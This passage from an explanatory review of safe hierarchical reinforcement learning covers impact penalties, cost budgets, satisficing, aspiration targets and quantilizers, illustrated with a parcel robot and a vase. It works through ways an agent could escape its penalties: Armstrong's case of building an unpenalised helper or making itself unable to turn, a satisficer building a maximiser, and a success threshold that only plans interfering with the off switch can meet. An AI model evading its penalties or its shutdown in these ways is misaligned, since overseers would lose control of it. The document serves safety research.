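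With k = 1, the whole-option comparison is the stepwise baseline, and with an option that lasts the entire episode, it is the inaction baseline. Option length therefore determines which baseline's faults the agent has, and splitting one option into two changes the penalty even though its formula stays the same. Long options also worsen the problem of the car on the highway, since the baseline for a 50-step overtaking manoeuvre is a car that nobody steers for 50 steps.

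Ascari and colleagues' estimate avoids part of this problem because it multiplies the safety of an option's separate steps instead of comparing its start and end states. Ten steps that are each 95% safe make an option that is about 60% safe, and one disastrous step brings the whole option close to 0 even if the end state looks fine. On their smaller map, the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, whatever it chooses. A check on the next action alone lets the agent drive right up to the pedestrians before forbidding it to continue, and braking may then fail. Scoring whole options cut violations by 75% compared with such a check, or by 98% with estimates learned beforehand.

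### When only the worker pays

An early attempt to build caution into the options themselves came from Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*. They started from the option-critic, a method that learns the options' policies and stopping rules together with the manager. To this they added a penalty for unpredictability. In the Q-learning update, the term in square brackets is the gap between what the agent expected and what it then found, known as the temporal-difference error, δ. The agent maximises

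Q(s₀, o₀) − ψ E[δ²],

where s₀ and o₀ are the state and option at the start of an episode, and ψ plays the part of λ. If an option often turns out better or worse than expected, δ² is large and the option loses value.

The penalty applies only to the policy inside each option. Jain and colleagues leave the rule for ending an option unchanged, and the manager still chooses options by expected return alone. They assume that safety is handled within each option.

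They first tested the idea on a four-room grid with a patch of ice. Each step on the ice earned a random reward between −15 and 15, with an average of 0, the same as an ordinary square. An agent without the penalty used the icy hallway and the clear one about equally often. With ψ = 0.05, it mostly used the clear one, and its return varied less from trial to trial. They then tested the idea on three Atari games, reporting average scores over 100 games.

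| ψ | MsPacman | Amidar | Q*Bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

A little caution raised the best score in every game, but the useful range is narrow and differs between games. At ψ = 0.15, the third game's score fell to less than a tenth of its original value, while the second game's score was still slightly above its original value.

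Unpredictable states are different from side effects. Once the robot in the parcel office has learned its Q-values, they predict the result of each move exactly, so δ is 0 on both routes and no value of ψ stops the robot from breaking the vase. The same penalty would keep it away from a harmless square where passers-by hand out tips of varying size. The experiments do support the narrower point that a designer can make each option cautious through its own objective, without any penalty on the manager.

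Other designs put a safety check at the lower level, and only the upper level learns. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), the manager proposes an action for the grid, and the lower layer either accepts it or replaces it with one that meets the immediate limits. The lower layer does nothing else and receives no reward.

A cautious lower level can mislead the manager, though. If a worker will not cross the vase's square, the manager observes only that the subgoal failed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the general problem, where a manager learns strange ways to compensate for a worker that cannot reliably reach its subgoals. It recommends measuring each skill's success separately before attributing a failure to the manager.

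### When both levels pay

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, provides the fullest test of a penalty at both levels. Its method, ITES, builds on HRAC and sets k, the limit on the distance to a subgoal, at 20 steps in the harder tasks and 10 in the easier ones.

The first addition is a cost model, a small neural network that estimates the probability that a nearby position is safe. It learns from the costs the agent has incurred so far, using equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples so that the more common kind doesn't dominate. Training then rewards the manager for choosing subgoals with a high estimated probability of safety. Because the estimate tends to be least certain near the edge of a hazard, this also pushes subgoals away from the edge.

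Safe subgoals were not enough, for two reasons. First, the manager learned to pick positions that were safe in themselves but lay behind an obstacle, which left the worker to find its own way round. Gorbov and colleagues therefore gave the manager a second estimate, the total cost expected over the rest of the episode, and a Lagrange multiplier to keep that cost within the budget. Second, the worker could break the limits on its way to a safe subgoal, for example by accelerating too hard.

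To penalize the worker, ITES uses a world model, a group of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. During training, the worker's policy runs inside this model for n imagined steps, with n drawn at random between 1 and k − 1. The cost model rates the last imagined state, and the worker loses reward if that state is likely to be unsafe. Gorbov and colleagues tried adding up the cost of every imagined state instead, but training became less stable and safety got worse. They attributed this to exploding gradients (updates that grow out of control over long calculations) and to prediction errors that accumulate as the model looks further ahead. Using a single random step gives the right average over many updates and avoids most of these problems. The penalty shapes the worker's policy during training, but the published algorithm has no step that blocks an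 unsafe action when the worker takes it.

In two of the harder tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk through a C-shaped or W-shaped maze, with a cost of 1 for each step too close to a wall. In another, a seven-joint robot arm has to push an object to a target without moving it through a forbidden area. The comparison agents in the table have no hierarchy. SafeDreamer plans inside a learned world model, TD3-Lagrangian uses a Lagrange multiplier, and TD3L/R adds practice on intermediate goals.

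| Task and cost budget | Agent | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze, 25 | ITES | 88% | 15.2 |
| | TD3L/R | 38% | 83.6 |
| | SafeDreamer | 0% | 13.0 |
| W-shaped maze, 200 | ITES | 35% | 183 |
| | TD3L/R | 5% | 154 |
| | SafeDreamer | 0% | 216 |
| Pushing, 25 | ITES | 42% | 12.8 |
| | TD3-Lagrangian | 5% | 54.7 |
| | SafeDreamer | 0% | 6.7 |

SafeDreamer's low costs in the first and third tasks don't count as a success. Gorbov and colleagues report that in the mazes, the single-level agents with low costs mostly stood still, as the parcel robot does at a high λ.

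The claim that ITES consistently keeps to the budget is a little too strong for the C-shaped maze, where the cost is 15.2 with a spread of 17.3 over five training runs. Costs cannot go below 0, and five costs between 0 and 25 could not have a spread that large, so at least one run must have exceeded the budget of 25.

The most useful comparison for deciding where to place the penalty is between ITES and HRAC-LAG, which is HRAC with a multiplier on the manager alone. In the C-shaped maze, both succeeded about 90% of the time, but ITES had 42% fewer cost violations. Gorbov and colleagues also switched off each half of their method, ITES, in that maze. Safety at the manager's level reduced cost the most. Adding it at the worker's level lowered the cost further and made it vary less, as expected if the worker's violations happen between subgoals. This is good evidence that both levels should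 be penalized, but it comes from one maze and five runs per version.

Gorbov and colleagues also tested the imagined rollouts without the manager, on an easier task from the Safety Gym benchmark in which a simple robot drives to a goal around hazardous circles. Safety costs rose considerably. The rollouts looked only 10 steps ahead, and the world model broke down when the researchers tried to look further. When a manager sets subgoals 10 steps away, 10 steps of foresight are enough, so in this respect the hierarchy helps the penalty work by keeping each prediction short.

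Designers have no rule for choosing either level's weight on a new task, so they still have to use trial and error. For the mazes and the arm, the safety term has a weight of 800 for the manager and 6 for the worker. For Safety Gym, the weights are 10 and 0.001. Part of the difference comes from the scale of the rewards.

The cost model can learn about the predefined hazards only when the agent runs into them. After 30,000 random steps in the C-shaped maze, the model identified between 20% and 30% of the hazardous positions, and it took about 500,000 steps to become reliable. Learning this way is acceptable when a simulated robot strays too near a wall, but much less so when the damage is irreversible. The Safety Gym tasks include a vase, a movable box that the robot can knock about without incurring a cost. Meeting the cost budget in these tasks shows that the agent avoids the marked circles,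 but its score would be the same if it had hit the vase on every trip.

### A helper that the penalty does not reach

The penalty can also be misplaced with AUP because the measure is based on what one particular agent could attain. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that such a penalty need not restrain a second agent that the first one builds.

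His example is a gridworld with two buttons. The robot earns its reward when any robot presses the blue button. The red button supplies the auxiliary reward and represents a power the designer doesn't want the robot to acquire. The robot starts eight moves from the red button, and the penalty, measured against the inaction baseline, applies whenever it comes closer than that. A short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one and a long corridor stays clear of it, so with a high λ the robot takes the long corridor, as intended.

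Now suppose the robot can assemble a helper and send it down the short corridor. When the helper stands next to the red button, the robot is still eight moves away. The robot's own attainable utility has not changed, so it incurs no penalty, and the helper presses the blue button sooner than the robot could have. The formula is based on one agent's best plan, so another agent's position affects the penalty only if it changes what the first agent could achieve.

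Armstrong argues that if the designer also counted the helper's abilities, the designer would have to define in advance what counts as a helper. The robot could get the same result with a boulder that rolls past the red button on its way to the blue one, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have attained if it had decided to turn.

Armstrong himself sets out most of the argument's limits. If the helper obeys the robot, the robot can reach the red button in one move by telling the helper to go there, so the penalty still applies. The robot therefore escapes it only by giving up some control. The helper is also constrained, because it must not change the robot's own prospects. In effect, the penalty weakens from a rule against gaining the ability to do something into a rule against doing it.

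Penalties for lost ability are harder to evade. A robot that gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper can no longer reach the red button, so it incurs a penalty. Armstrong concludes that a helper mostly neutralises AUP, which was meant to limit power, but leaves the spirit of relative reachability intact. Naiff and Goel agree that the problem does not directly break measures based on reachability. They add that the problem arises only if creating the helper itself escapes the penalty.

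In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong argues that with a stepwise inaction baseline, a helper defeats every impact measure, including those that depend only on the state of the world. Once the helper is acting, the first agent does nothing, so its latest action always matches the baseline and the penalty is always 0.

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) expects some penalties to work in the designer's favour. An agent that loses reward when it becomes less flexible has a reason to build only helpers that it can easily stop or redirect, if resources are scarce and the future is uncertain. This prediction about incentives fits Armstrong's finding about lost ability, but Holtman does not test it.

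In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one commenter asked who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, and doubted that any simple measure could settle such questions in a complex world. Turner replied that simple measures had already scaled well to complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction in measuring impact. His fix is to use the agent's task reward as the auxiliary reward. To keep this measure low, a helper would have to stop the agent from getting better at its task, so the agent would have no reason to build one. He granted that a gap remained in how the penalty measures inaction, and expected a better design to close it. His reply is reasonable for ordinary damage, but good results in complex environments are weak evidence about helpers, since none of the tests of AUP described so far was designed to give the agent one.

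Taken literally, Armstrong's argument hardly applies to a worker trained in the same system as its manager. The parcel robot's manager and worker share a body, so anything near the worker is also near the manager. The manager can also give the worker a new subgoal every few steps, and this kind of control makes the penalty count a helper's abilities again. The argument applies more strongly when an agent passes work to a separate system, as language-model agents do.

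However, Armstrong also states the problem in a more general form that does apply to a hierarchy. An agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own future actions. A robot that makes itself unable to turn could walk down the short corridor without a penalty, because it could no longer reach the red button from there. An option that always runs to its end restricts the robot in the same way. In Armstrong's gridworld, a one-way door just before the blue button prevents any return. Suppose the robot's only option is "go to the blue button", which uses the short corridor, and the designer compares only the states at the option's start and end. The robot is eight moves from the red button at the start and cannot reach it at all at the end. The penalty was meant for gains in ability, and this comparison shows none, so the robot walks past the red button without a penalty and without having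 built anything.

A penalty computed over options can also fail in the parcel office. Suppose attainable utility means the most reward the manager could collect with its present options. If none of those options involves a vase, breaking the vase doesn't lower the manager's attainable utility, so it brings no penalty. Both faults disappear if the designer computes attainable utility over single actions, for the whole robot, and applies the penalty at every step. This gives up some of the efficiency that made the hierarchy attractive, because those values now have to be learned for single actions.

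## Setting limits on each subgoal

A penalty or a cost budget limits the damage a worker may do, but doesn't determine when the worker has done enough. Arbital's definition of a task adds a stopping point by bounding space, time and effort. Carrying one parcel to one desk fits this definition, but delivering as many parcels as possible doesn't, because the worker can always raise its score by putting in more effort to deliver another.

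### Why a capped reward does not end the work

Capping an agent's reward may not make it stop. In Arbital's example, a broomstick with a capped reward keeps adding buckets of water to a cauldron because each one raises the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose the top score is 1, the broomstick sees a 1% chance that its camera is wrong and the cauldron isn't full, and each further bucket halves that chance. Its expected score rises from 0.99 to 0.995 and then to 0.9975, but never reaches 1.

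The parcel robot has some protection against endless checking because it loses a point for every move. Suppose it can use a move to check that the parcel is on the desk, and each check halves its estimated probability that the parcel isn't there. At 12%, a check adds an expected 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 points, which is more than the point it loses, so the robot checks. At 6%, another check would add only 0.6 points, so it stops. This protection depends on the size of the reward. If a delivery added 2,000 points instead of 20, the robot would keep checking until the probability fell to 0.1%.

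A satisficing agent accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold, which puts the limit on plans instead of outcomes. With the broomstick's threshold of 0.95, a plan that is 99% likely to fill the cauldron and one that is 99.5% likely both pass, so the agent gains nothing from further effort to raise the probability.

The threshold permits a plan that floods the workshop, and also one that fills the cauldron and then wrecks the building. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a satisficing agent might build a second agent that maximises, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

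A threshold can require bad behaviour. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the broomstick off before it finishes. Plans that leave the switch alone then succeed at most 90% of the time, so only plans that interfere with the switch can meet a 95% threshold. The designer must therefore set the threshold below the probability that people will let the agent finish.

A bound on the manager's goal doesn't bound the workers. In HIRO, for example, workers lose reward in proportion to their distance from the subgoal, so the reward favours correcting their position continually until the manager issues the next subgoal. Every part of the system that optimises something needs its own stopping point, even a routine that tidies the agent's memory.

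### A threshold for the parcel robot

Suppose the carrying worker accepts any policy that reaches the desk within 8 moves with a probability of at least 0.95, then picks the accepted policy with the smallest side-effect penalty. The parcel office is deterministic, so the short route and the detour both pass. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 10 for the short route and 0 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. Any positive λ gives the same order, so the designer no longer has to choose one.

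The time limit now matters instead. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on one move in ten, leaving it in place. It then arrives within 8 moves on 99.96% of trips by the short route and 96.2% by the detour, so both routes still pass. With a limit of 7 moves, the detour succeeds on only 85% of trips, so the worker rejects it and takes the short route, breaking the vase.

This rule also solves a case that no value of λ could. With the carpet in the upper row and a penalty of 9 for marking it, the robot broke the vase at a low λ and stayed put at a high one. Under the threshold rule, staying put fails because the parcel never arrives, and the detour has a lower penalty (9) than the short route (10).

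This rule has a drawback in the narrow corridor, where every route to the desk crosses the vase. The short route is the only policy that passes, so the worker takes it, and would do so even if the penalty were a thousand times larger. Researchers who study agents with several objectives often put the safety objective first instead. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) describe such a method in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*. The agent first brings the safety objective up to a threshold, then does its task as well as it can without letting safety fall below that threshold. In the parcel office, the worker could reject every plan with a penalty above 5 and take the remaining plan with the highest reward.

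| Office | Weighted sum, λ = 1 | Weighted sum, λ = 2 | Delivery threshold first | Penalty limit of 5 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free upper row | detour | detour | detour | detour |
| Carpeted upper row, charge of 9 | breaks the vase | stays put | detour | stays put |
| Corridor with no way round | breaks the vase | stays put | breaks the vase | stays put |

With a penalty limit between 9 and 10, the agent would leave the vase intact in all three offices and still deliver the parcel in the first two. Limits therefore still need tuning, but they replace λ with a number in the same units as the penalty, which helps when the designer can interpret those units.

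Another drawback of putting delivery first is that the worker chooses among passing plans solely by lowest penalty, so nothing offsets a fault in the penalty measure. If the measure uses the starting state as its baseline, a worker with two moves to spare would use them to take a customer's sushi off the belt. It would be safer to set a threshold on the penalty as well and let the worker choose any plan that meets both thresholds.

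Smith and colleagues prefer to avoid fixed thresholds altogether. A designer may not know the right threshold in advance, and a priority that fades gradually may match what people want better than one that vanishes at a certain point. They pass each objective's value x through a curve before adding the results. The version that did best, which they call split-function exp-log loss aversion, is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) for x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

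One method uses a curve under which each additional point gained counts for less and each additional point lost counts for more. Smith and colleagues compared it with the thresholded method on BreakableBottles, a task in which an agent brings two bottles from one end of a row of squares to the other. The agent can carry both at once, but it then has a 10% chance of dropping one on a square along the way, where the bottle breaks and the agent loses 50 points. The agent using the curve learned the task faster.

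The curve removes the threshold, but the robot's choice still depends on how the penalty is scaled. In the corridor, delivery is worth ln 17 ≈ 2.8 and a vase with a penalty of 10 counts as 1 − e¹⁰, or about −22,000, so the robot stays put. If the designer divides the penalty by ten, as the original version of AUP does in this office, the vase counts as 1 − e ≈ −1.7. The total is then 1.1, which is better than staying put, so the robot breaks the vase. Smith and colleagues' general method includes a scaling factor for each objective, which has the same role as λ, but they left it at 1 in these experiments.

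### A bounded goal with an unbounded penalty

A designer can also keep the weighted sum and limit only the task's side of it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose that an AI maximise

U = u − μR,

where u is the score for its task, R measures its impact on the world and μ is the penalty weight. They want u to have an upper bound that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, and R to have none. Otherwise the AI could accept a very large impact in return for a very large gain on its task.

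If the parcel robot earns at most 20 points for one delivery and μ is 1, no plan with an impact above 20 can score higher than staying put. If it instead earns points for every parcel it delivers, without limit, a shortcut through a wall might bring hundreds of extra deliveries, and no fixed penalty for damaging the wall is certain to outweigh them. Bounding the subgoal therefore makes the penalty easier to set, because the designer knows the most the robot could gain by causing damage.

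The other half of the proposal is hard to meet because some impact measures have an upper bound. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's suggested measures groups possible worlds by the values of a great many variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and takes the largest change in any group's probability compared with a world where the AI was never switched on. A change in probability cannot exceed 1, so this R cannot either. Unreachability and relative reachability also cannot exceed 1 at any one step. With such a measure, μ has to be larger than the whole range of u for the worst damage to outweigh the task, and once the measure reaches its upper bound, the penalty cannot distinguish a disaster from a worse one.

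### Aiming at a value instead of above it

A threshold sets only a minimum, so a satisficing agent may overshoot it by any amount. Aspiration-based designs prevent this by having the designer set a target for the expected total of a quantity, such as litres of water in the cauldron. The agent plans to hit the target, and a higher total counts as a miss.

The method passes the target on from state to state. Suppose the broomstick can make two trips to the well and has a target of 45 litres. For each trip, it can take a small 10-litre bucket, take a large 40-litre one, or stay at home. The large bucket tips over on one trip in four, so it brings back 30 litres on average.

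1. The broomstick works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach. With one trip left, the range is 0 to 30 litres. At the start it is 0 to 60, so 45 is feasible.
2. It works out the same range for each choice on the first trip. Staying at home gives 0 to 30, the small bucket 10 to 40 and the large bucket 30 to 60. Only the last range contains 45, so it takes the large bucket.
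3. The target lay halfway along the range for the large bucket, so the new target lies halfway along the range for the remaining trip, at 15 litres.
4. No single choice brings exactly 15 litres. The broomstick picks the small bucket with probability 3/4 and the large one with probability 1/4, which gives 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15.

The expected total is 30 + 15 = 45. Each step keeps the average exact, so the agent always meets a feasible target if its model of the world is correct.

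However, the method matches the target exactly only on average. The new target after the first trip is 15 litres whether or not the bucket tipped over, and the cauldron can end up with anything from 0 to 80 litres. The household would presumably want less variation, which a fuller version of the method would have to treat as a separate requirement.

The last step lets the agent choose among mixtures that meet the target on average, and it can make this choice by comparing their side effects. For example, staying at home or taking the large bucket, with equal probability, also gives 15 litres on average. If the large bucket sometimes splashes the carpet, the first mixture is better because it uses that bucket half as often. A target alone would not ensure that the agent chooses the mixture with fewer side effects. A broomstick that uses the large bucket on both trips with probability 3/4,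 and otherwise stays at home all day, also averages 45 litres, but always goes to an extreme.

*Aspiration-based designs: Outlook*, a self-described teaser for later work, extends the idea to several quantities, such as the apples an agent buys and the money it spends. The range of reachable totals becomes a region in a space with one dimension per quantity. The region's corners come from policies that each maximise a different combination of the quantities. The agent rescales its target region from one state to the next, much as the broomstick rescaled its target of 45 litres.

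The extension to hierarchies consists of one paragraph and a diagram of two levels, and there is not yet a tested algorithm for using target values for subtasks. A parcel manager might, for example, set its carrying worker a target of one delivered parcel, about seven moves, and almost no loss of attainable utility. Choosing such targets would require knowing which combinations the worker can reach, so the worker would have to learn the limits of its abilities as well as a policy. The sketch doesn't cover how the manager would obtain those limits, how errors in them would affect the guarantee, or what should happen when a worker misses its target.

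### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer relies on a trusted source of behaviour, such as a record of how people do the job, whereas thresholds and targets rely on the designer's choice of quantity. The agent ranks the source's possible actions by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the source takes it. It copies the source when q = 1, and as q approaches 0 it always picks the best action the source ever takes.

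The guarantee holds because keeping only a fraction q of the source's behaviour raises the probability of any single action by at most a factor of 1/q. The expected amount of any harm that can't be negative therefore rises by at most the same factor, even if nobody has defined or measured that harm. At q = 0.1, the agent's expected harm is at most ten times the source's, and at q = 0.01 it is at most a hundred times. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that quantilizing is also the best strategy among those with this kind of limit.

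Suppose a careful person carries parcels through the office, takes the detour almost every time and breaks the vase on 0.5% of trips. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer breaks it on at most 5% of trips. It reaches 5% when all the harmful trips rank in the top tenth, as they do here because the person breaks the vase by taking the faster route.

| q | Average reward | Trips that break the vase |
|---|---|---|
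| 1 | 14.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.10 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 15 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 16 | 100% |

The quantilizer does poorly in this office because the faster trips also do more damage. If the person's trips differed mainly in harmless ways, such as some wandering for twelve moves, choosing from the best tenth would save time at little risk. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, similarly treats q as dangerous to adjust, because each change seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the agent fails, possibly all at once. It also asks where a trusted source would come from and how a designer could estimate how much harm that source does.

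Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. He splits an agent's true performance into the reward it receives and a hidden part that the reward omits. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k under the source, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected reward minus k/q. Side effects fit this condition when they only do harm. If a broken vase lowers true performance by 100 points, k is 0.5, and the 0.1-quantilizer's true performance is at least 14.1 − 5 = 9.1.

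The guarantee weakens when the hidden part can also be positive. Suppose that on the slowest 5% of trips the person stops to water the plants, which is worth 10 points. This adds 0.5 points per trip on average and cancels the average loss from broken vases, so k is 0 and the source seems to do no harm. The quantilizer keeps the fast trips, drops the watering and still loses 5 points per trip to broken vases. Carey's bound loosens as the largest possible hidden benefit grows, and if that benefit has no limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee.

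Carey then tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a car has to climb out of a valley but earns reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot has to hop forward but earns reward for leaning. In the third, video pinball, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score forever, which Carey counted as a fault. The training data came from 901 human attempts at the car task, 3,835 at the hopping task and 380 at pinball.

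Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the faulty reward on all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true performance. The quantilizers improved substantially on plain imitation only on the hopper task, at q = 0.01. They were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. This may be partly because a quantilizer learns from fewer examples. The best tenth of 380 games is only 38, and a neural network trained on them may copy them badly. These experiments give good reason to prefer a quantilizer to an agent that maximises a faulty reward, but little reason to prefer it to a good imitation of a careful person.

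*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to make its successors or helpers quantilize. MIRI's more hopeful summary is that a quantilizer will rarely hand the job to a maximiser if the trusted source would find that bizarre. In a hierarchy, whether this holds depends on what the source's record covers. If the record shows only which subtask people chose next, a quantilizing manager can copy their choices while its workers maximise freely within each subtask.

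### How limits combine

The full parcel job has four subtasks (go to the parcel, lift it, carry it, put it down), and setting a limit on each one does not set the same limit on the whole job. If each subtask succeeds 95% of the time whenever the previous ones have succeeded, the whole job succeeds 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. Each subtask would need a success rate of 0.95^(1/4), or about 98.7%, for the whole job to succeed 95% of the time.

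This stricter threshold can make the worker break the vase again. On the slippery floor, the detour takes 8 moves or fewer on 96.2% of trips, so a carrying worker that needs 98.7% rejects it. Only the short route passes, at 99.96%. Raising the limit to 9 moves brings the detour to 99.2%, so the worker can use it and avoid the vase. A designer who requires more reliability from each subtask therefore also has to allow more time, or the careful plans will be the first to miss the threshold.

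Quantilizers combine less well. An agent that quantilizes four subtasks separately with q = 0.1 can make each choice 10 times as likely, and a particular sequence of four choices 10,000 times as likely.

| Subtasks | Overall success with 95% each | Success each needs for 95% overall | Worst-case factor with q = 0.1 each | q each needs for an overall factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 10 | 0.1 |
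| 4 | 81% | 98.7% | 10,000 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% | 10 billion | 0.79 |

The factor of 10,000 applies to harm that requires a particular combination of choices. Suppose a person saves a little time in one of ten ways at each of four stages, and one of the ten always involves leaning on the same shelf. The shelf falls only if the person leans on it all four times, which happens on one job in 10,000. If leaning is always the fastest choice, the quantilizer leans every time and the shelf always falls. The vase, by contrast, breaks within a single subtask, so the risk to it still rises by no more than a factor of ten if the other subtasks don't affect how the carrying worker behaves.

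With ten subtasks, each worker would have to keep 79% of the source's behaviour to hold the overall factor at 10, which leaves little room to improve on the source. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly when the same situation comes up repeatedly.

One way round this is to quantilize the whole policy instead of its parts. For a Markov decision process, the agent can compare how often it visits each state with how often the trusted policy does, and maximise its reward minus a penalty for the largest ratio between the two. If the vase ends up broken 0.5% of the time when the person does the job, and the agent keeps the ratio at 10 or below, the vase ends up broken at most 5% of the time when the agent does it, however many subtasks the job has. The time needed to compute such a policy grows only moderately with the number of states, but the algorithm requires the rules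 of the environment and the trusted policy's visits to every state. The method also protects only against harm that adds up state by state. And it loses much of the benefit of the hierarchy, because a designer can't safely reuse a worker that is safe only as part of one whole policy.

Limits on damage also add up across workers. Four workers that may each incur a penalty of 5 can together incur 20, the penalty for breaking two vases. Lowering each limit to 1.25 keeps the total at 5, but a small, unavoidable scratch would then put the carrying worker over its limit, even if the other three subtasks cause no damage. As with a shared cost budget, the manager has to divide the allowance among the workers, and the best division depends on the subtasks still to come.

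### Whether subgoals limit themselves

A designer sets all of these limits. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that a subgoal already has limits of its own. They imagine a baker who cares only about making a chocolate cake and wouldn't mind if the oven melted once the cake was done. But the baker first has to get cocoa powder, and must do so without melting the oven or breaking the eggs, because both are still needed for the cake. An agent pursuing a subgoal therefore has to keep its other subgoals achievable, a limit that doesn't apply when it pursues its final goal.

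Wentworth and Lorell's next example is a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so baking a cake for one of them must not use up ingredients or ruin tools that any likely dish might need. Other chefs work there too, so the chef should put leftover eggs where the others will look for them. Nearly every dish needs clean plates, counter space and money. Wentworth and Lorell hope that goals outside the kitchen also share a short list of needs. An agent that protected those needs would avoid interfering with most people's goals. They suggest building an agent out of subgoals limited in this way, with no final goal.

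The argument fits side effects well and resembles attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward, which also protect what later tasks might need. But it describes how a sensible planner treats a subgoal, and reinforcement learning doesn't train workers that way. Dietterich's usual pseudo-reward gives a worker credit only for reaching the desk, regardless of the state in which it leaves the office. To make the worker protect what later subtasks need, the designer would have to include the value of those subtasks in the pseudo-reward, which makes the worker harder to reuse.

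Several commenters on Wentworth and Lorell's post doubted that the caution would extend far enough. One pointed out that the chefs share a goal, so their cooperation is little evidence of how an agent would treat anyone else. Another recalled a friend who played loud dance music in a wood at night and saw no one to disturb, while the commenter thought of the sleeping animals. A third observed that a chef's restraint does little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Similarly, no subtask of the mail round needs the vase, so a worker that protected every other subtask perfectly would still break it.

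Another objection is that progress towards a large goal sometimes requires blocking smaller ones. For example, a head chef who closes a restaurant for renovation rightly makes every other chef's work impossible for a while. A commenter also argued that the whole argument fails in law enforcement and war, where each side gains by making the other's subgoals harder.

One commenter predicted that an agent with no final goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply from the post's side was that it would do so only where this left other plans unharmed, and would make the batteries and robots easy for others to use. This answer assumes that the constraints exist and that someone can write them down. Wentworth and Lorell propose a research programme to find them, which would divide each problem in a class of optimisation problems into subproblems and look for constraints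 that recur. They also suggest training a system alongside many copies of itself on shared goals and seeing what it learns.

A planner that cannot optimise everything at once could assign a penalty weight to each resource and penalise each subtask for what it takes from the others. These weights would be closely related to Lagrange multipliers. For example, the designer could allow the carrying worker to touch the vase but set the penalty according to the vase's value to every other plan. Whether very different goals would lead to similar weights is an open question.

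The most practical objection was that fixed constraints tend to be either too easy to circumvent or too restrictive, since a rule strict enough to stop a clever worker from circumventing it may also block ordinary work. The commenter preferred an agent that has a rough sense of how reversible its actions normally are, and that stops and asks when an action falls outside that range. In the corridor, such a worker would stop in front of the vase and let its manager, or the person who wanted the parcel, decide what to do.

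## Moving skills and penalties to a new domain

Some of the routes, penalties and limits that the parcel robot learned in one office will be wrong in the next. Amodei and colleagues expected the penalty to transfer best, because side effects may be more alike across tasks than goals are. They suggested learning it over many tasks and storing it in its own parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), separate from those used to pursue the goal. Similarly, some agents keep a learned model of their surroundings when they start a new task and relearn only the values. Amodei and colleagues also thought that a penalty known to produce safe behaviour on one task might be easier to show to be safe on the next.

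### One safe agent for several tasks

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, provide the most direct test of this idea. They trained two agents side by side in SafeLife, the environment based on the Game of Life. The task agent earns the ordinary reward. The safe agent trains on levels of its own, and its only reward is a step-by-step measure of side effects. In the task agent's levels the safe agent never acts, but it assigns a probability to each action it would take there. The task agent then learns by reducing

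L + β · D(p, z),

where L is its usual training loss, p and z are the action probabilities of the task agent and the safe agent, D is the distance between them, and β plays the part of λ. One of the two distances they tried, the Jensen-Shannon distance, compares each set of probabilities with their average m = (p + z)/2:

D(p, z) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ z ln(z/m).

It is 0 when the agents agree completely and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when they have no action in common.

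Suppose the parcel robot is beside the vase, and the safe agent never moves onto the vase but chooses among the other four actions with equal probability. If the task agent always moves right, onto the vase, the distance is 0.69. If it always moves up, the distance is 0.38, so training favours moving up. On a square where nothing can break, the safe agent chooses among all five actions with equal probability, and any task agent that always picks the same one is at a distance of 0.42. The safe agent therefore steers the robot away from the vase, but elsewhere it pushes the robot towards acting at random. The distance also cannot exceed 0.69, however much damage the next step would do.

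To test whether a safe agent could be reused, Miret and colleagues trained one on a single task, froze it, and used it to train new task agents on other tasks. The tasks were SafeLife's creation and removal tasks, each with or without spawners. For comparison, they trained agents with an ordinary penalty subtracted from the reward. They evaluated the agents every 100,000 steps on 100 levels outside the training set.

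| New task | Safe agent's original task | Task performance against the ordinary penalty | Side effects against the ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Create | slightly better | slightly more |
| Create | Remove | about the same | about the same |
| Remove, with spawners | Create, no spawners | better; the penalised agent failed the task | the penalised agent caused few because it did little |
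| Create, with spawners | Remove, no spawners | about the same | about the same |

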